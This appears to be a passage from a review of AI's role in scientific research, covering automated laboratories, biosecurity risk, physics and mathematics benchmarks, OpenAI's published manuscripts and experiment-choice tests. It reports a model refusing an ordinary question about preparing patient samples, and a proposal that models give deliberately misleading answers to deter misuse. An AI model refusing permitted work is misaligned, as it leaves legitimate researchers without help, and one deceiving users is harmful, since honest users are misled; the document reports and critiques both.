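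AutoDNA connects more than 20 instruments, so most people could not afford to own one. Sharing one is more realistic, and the system can schedule several users' experiments at once. A similar project gives some idea of the running costs. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for the robotic laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, down from the previous best of $698. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the goal and set the limits, and that some of the improvement came from better materials that Ginkgo's staff prepared. A novice would have had trouble planning the project this way or preparing the materials.

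### Wider access to research and to dangerous skills

Biologists call knowledge "dual-use" when it can serve both research and harm. If AI helps a student learn to grow cells six days sooner, a small laboratory with nobody to teach the method can start work it would otherwise have skipped. Shared automated laboratories could help more, by letting people investigate a good question without years of practice at the bench.

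The same help could reach someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make one. The Active Site trial offers only limited reassurance. The models it tested are out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. But the participants had advantages that a lone attacker would lack, including a stocked laboratory and tasks that the organisers had separated and simplified. The trial doesn't show that any of them could have carried out a whole project alone.

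Automated laboratories may change the risk more than better chatbots do. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) argues that most of the obstacles in the Active Site trial disappear if a novice can have AI design an experiment and then send it to trained staff or robots to carry out. Nobody has measured how well this works. The operators of an automated laboratory can at least check what customers ask for, which is impossible when somebody works in private.

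Safeguards on the models have been a weak barrier so far, and they get in the way of honest users. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Open-weight models answered it, and an expert colleague rated the best two of their answers above the older Opus 5's. This was a single question, but it suggests that strict safeguards on one company's model can send legitimate researchers to other models without keeping the information from anyone.

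Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This could work against a malicious novice, but a model can't reliably distinguish malicious users from honest ones. An honest student given such an answer would be in the same position as the 27 people in the Active Site trial who were still using the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt.

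## Scientific analysis and research judgment

Science involves more than handling materials. Suppose a biologist notices that a compound kills cancer cells and also activates a certain protein. The biologist has to choose a question (does the protein cause the deaths?), design a test (block the protein and see whether the cells survive), analyse the measurements, check the analysis for mistakes, and judge whether the answer matters. By late 2026, AI agents were extremely good at the analysis once somebody had stated the problem exactly. The evidence on how well they choose questions and experiments is much less consistent.

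### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, without hints, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The table shows how many problems each agent got right.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
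|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost $2.33 per problem on average. The one problem it missed was to find the equation behind a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' work. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of those answers turned out to be right.

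Many contributors made their problems by changing a calculation from a recent paper. One problem takes a published five-dimensional result about a relative of a black hole and asks for the four-dimensional answer. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. An expert would probably have noticed the mistake, but a beginner would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and graded only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), a paper on another set of physics problems, notes that a number that matches the reference answer doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid. The failures it reports included missing arguments as well as algebra errors.

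A beginner could paste one of the 50 problems into an agent and probably get the right answer, but could hardly have written the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach an exact calculation only late in their work, after building a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. Chandra and colleagues also say that, in their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details people find uninteresting and seldom switch to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. These are impressions, and other physicists' experiences may differ.

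The problems resemble the first projects that supervisors give new researchers. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should no longer assign such projects just to get the result. This raises the same worry about training as the automation of routine security work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when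 the manuscripts were released. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, which would have shown how much guidance the model received.

If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would make the success rate much easier to judge.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and that the other two relied on the faulty work. The company also corrected 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside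 experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but it reflects only errors that someone noticed within a day. About 42% of the main results have proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean, which rules out such errors. Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a correct manuscript may be of little use if nobody can follow it. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

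Experts also have to judge whether a result is as new as it looks, which a Lean proof can't show. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

### Two amateurs and the experts who checked their results

A beginner who gets a new mathematical result from AI is in much the same position as Bauerschmidt's stranger. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that mathematician Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price used a single prompt and didn't know what the problem was about.

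The problem concerns "primitive" sets of whole numbers, in which no number divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Each number a in the set adds 1/(a log a) to the set's score. Erdős and his colleagues guessed that if all the numbers in a set are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. The best proven limit had been about 1.4.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tidied version of the model's idea. It produces a chain of numbers by starting with one number and repeatedly dividing by a randomly chosen factor. After 12, for example, the next number is 4 (44% probability), 6 (28%) or 3 (28%). Every number in the chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that a random chain hits each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The proof builds chains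 for which the probability of hitting a large number is close to that number's contribution to the score, so the score can't be much more than 1.

Price sent the model's answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who realised it was special and alerted experts. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, had tried to solve the problem himself. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, then shortened the proof. Barreto also used another company's software to check the proof in Lean, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

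Price needed very little mathematics to get the proof, partly because the problem came from a public website where experts had collected more than 1,000 of Erdős's problems and stated them exactly. But it took a trained student to recognise the proof's value and specialists to make it useful. Their paper, with Price as one of its eight authors, also settles other open problems with the same method, some with more help from AI.

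David Niedbala Giraudin, who has no formal mathematical training either, took a larger part in the work. In *A counterexample to a conjecture of Thakur on Carlitz-Wieferich primes*, Giraudin (2026) disproved a 2015 suggestion by the mathematician Dinesh Thakur about a rare kind of polynomial (an expression such as T² + 3T + 1) in number systems built on an odd prime number p. Thakur suggested that the highest power in such a polynomial is always a multiple of p, and two other mathematicians came to believe it after extensive computer searches. Giraudin's example has a highest power of 5 in a system where p is 19. It was one of about three billion billion candidates, too many to try them all.

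Giraudin set the direction and the criteria for a good problem. Claude Opus 4.8, used through an ordinary paid subscription, proposed specific problems, supplied the mathematics, ran the calculations and drafted the paper. Giraudin couldn't check the mathematics directly, so several independent programs repeated the calculations, and then Thakur verified the example. Thakur also simplified some of the checks and pointed out which related cases mathematicians had already settled.

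A counterexample is an ideal result for an amateur because it can be easy to check, and a short program can confirm this one in a few seconds. Both cases show that people without training can now obtain new mathematics. Like Otto's WordPress flaw, they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Price, for example, routinely gave the model Erdős problems to see what it would produce.

### Choosing the next experiment

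Laboratory scientists have to choose experiments before they have results to check. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well AI agents make such choices, using 20 tasks from real drug and genetics research records. Each agent saw what a laboratory knew at a given point and had to decide what to do next. Biologists reviewed every task, and the grading used 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task, based on what the laboratory had decided.

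GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents in the test were better at reading evidence than at acting on it. On average, they met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task resembled the biologist's problem with the cancer cells. The records covered four treatments that killed cells, one of which strongly activated a signalling pathway early on. They didn't show whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues advised GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish causation from correlation, its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

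When given a one-sentence hint on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, GPT-6 Astra changed to the right decision each time. It seems to have had the knowledge but needed to be told where to apply it, like the code-reviewing model that found far more bugs when researchers told it which rule to check. Whoever wrote the hints knew the answers, which makes it easier to give useful advice. But an experienced scientist might suggest "look for the cause" without knowing the answer, and a beginner might not think of it.

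LabBench may be too harsh because it treats the laboratory's decision as the correct one. A laboratory may choose an experiment because it is cheap or familiar, and another choice may be just as good. Reilly and colleagues' company, Gamow Labs, sells such tasks, so it benefits if they appear difficult and important.

OpenAI has its own tests of how well AI handles messy biological evidence. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes one that covers judgements in computational biology, such as whether a pattern is real or noise. In November, OpenAI added BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on charts from published papers may miss. BioBasicsBench mainly tests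 interpretation of results, so an agent could do well on it and still choose the wrong experiment on LabBench.

### An agent that chose experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives almost the opposite impression of AI's judgement. It uses eight AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test planned the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model then interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

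Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. If an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would need 10 hours. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all above the human level. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Both tests ask an agent to choose experiments, but they differ in several ways:

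| | LabBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Drug discovery and genomics | AI research |
| Task | Make one decision from existing records | Improve a score over many experiments |
| Feedback | None | A clear score after each submission |
| Standard | What the laboratory decided | The best human attempt |
| Best result | 40.8% of criteria | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

The feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, a model that chooses a poor experiment sees a poor score and can try something else, whereas in LabBench it has to be right the first time. To test how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it and the method of calculating it in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5 lost the same share, it would fall from 2.3 times the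 expert standard to about 1.1, but the experts in that comparison could see their scores.

Models may also know more about AI research than about drug discovery. The hints in LabBench are evidence against this being the main explanation, because they added no biology.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found no component that was missing from the published literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

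Everyone in TasteVal received a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure how well models choose what to study. In biology, each experiment is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, as Fang, Li and colleagues explain in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). An agent that learns well from a hundred quick experiments may be much less useful to a laboratory that can afford only three.

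### What people decided in the Ginkgo experiment

Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, where GPT-5 designed experiments to make a test protein more cheaply, could run far more than three. According to Buntz, people from Ginkgo and OpenAI discussed several possible problems and settled on making proteins without living cells. They also chose the goal, a lower cost per gram, and the limits within which GPT-5 could work. GPT-5 then decided the details of each mixture, which the robots made and tested.

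GPT-5 designed experiments reliably. The team found basic design flaws in only two of the 480 plates (trays that hold many small samples) its experiments filled. Software also checked its designs and limited them to experiments the robots could carry out. Before it had internet access, GPT-5 suggested replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper one. The same replacement had been central to the previous record, set by a team led by Michael Jewett.

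The biggest improvement came when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and Jewett's paper, and also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Because they made these changes at the same time, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own team's.

This project had a single number to improve and a laboratory that could test thousands of mixtures, so it was much more like TasteVal than LabBench. Choosing such a problem was probably one of the team's most important contributions. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said people were still good at picking which questions to pursue.

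### Work that nobody was doing

Mathematics has the clearest evidence that AI is completing work experts had left undone. Erdős's problem had been open for 60 years and Thakur's question for 11. Some of OpenAI's results answer questions so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself.

But some questions may have gone unanswered because few people cared about them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and Lean had checked only one. This is one mathematician's opinion of work in one field, but it suggests that a count of solved problems overstates how much valuable work AI has made feasible.

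Repeating other people's calculations is another neglected job, and agents now seem good enough to do much of it. GPT-6 Astra exposed errors in several of the 50 expert solutions in *TheoPhysEval*. Experts who re-graded other physics tests also found errors in them, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

Suppose an agent as accurate as GPT-6 Astra repeated 1,000 published calculations, 50 of which were wrong. At $2.33 each, this would cost about $2,300. The agent's answers would differ from the 50 wrong results and, because of its own mistakes, from about 19 of the right ones. Experts would then have to examine about 69 calculations instead of 1,000. But someone would first have to state each calculation as exactly as the problems in the test, which could take longer than the checking.

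Small laboratories and researchers who study rare diseases could benefit from cheap analysis of data they already have. Choosing new experiments is riskier for them. Reilly and colleagues point out that each biological experiment takes weeks and uses up material. A large company can recover from a bad choice by running another experiment, but a group with only a few patient samples may have none left.

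### Too many papers to check

Journals were already short of mathematicians to review papers before OpenAI's release. Lauren Williams of Harvard told Castelvecchi that AI can produce convincing proofs whose mistakes take a long time to find. Researchers often ask another language model to look for errors, but these models miss many and report some that don't exist.

The October manuscripts created a lot of checking work at once. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming, at about 40 pages. If 58% of the 372 groups of results lack a Lean proof, people must check about 216. At two working days each, which is optimistic for research mathematics, this would take one mathematician about two years. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing so many files at once showed power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians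 to stop working with OpenAI.

Mathematicians can usually put off reading a proof more safely than the volunteers who maintain curl can put off reading a security report, since an unread report may leave users in danger. Outsiders may be hurt most if experts start deleting unsolicited AI proofs, because an amateur with a correct one will have more trouble finding someone like Thakur to check it.

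A Lean proof would let an expert trust the reasoning before deciding whether to spend time on it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. The extra work may be small for a company with such a model. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in formal language and verify it, which added about a fifth to the time. Even with Lean proofs, experts would still have to read the statements to find the seven in 30 that interest them.
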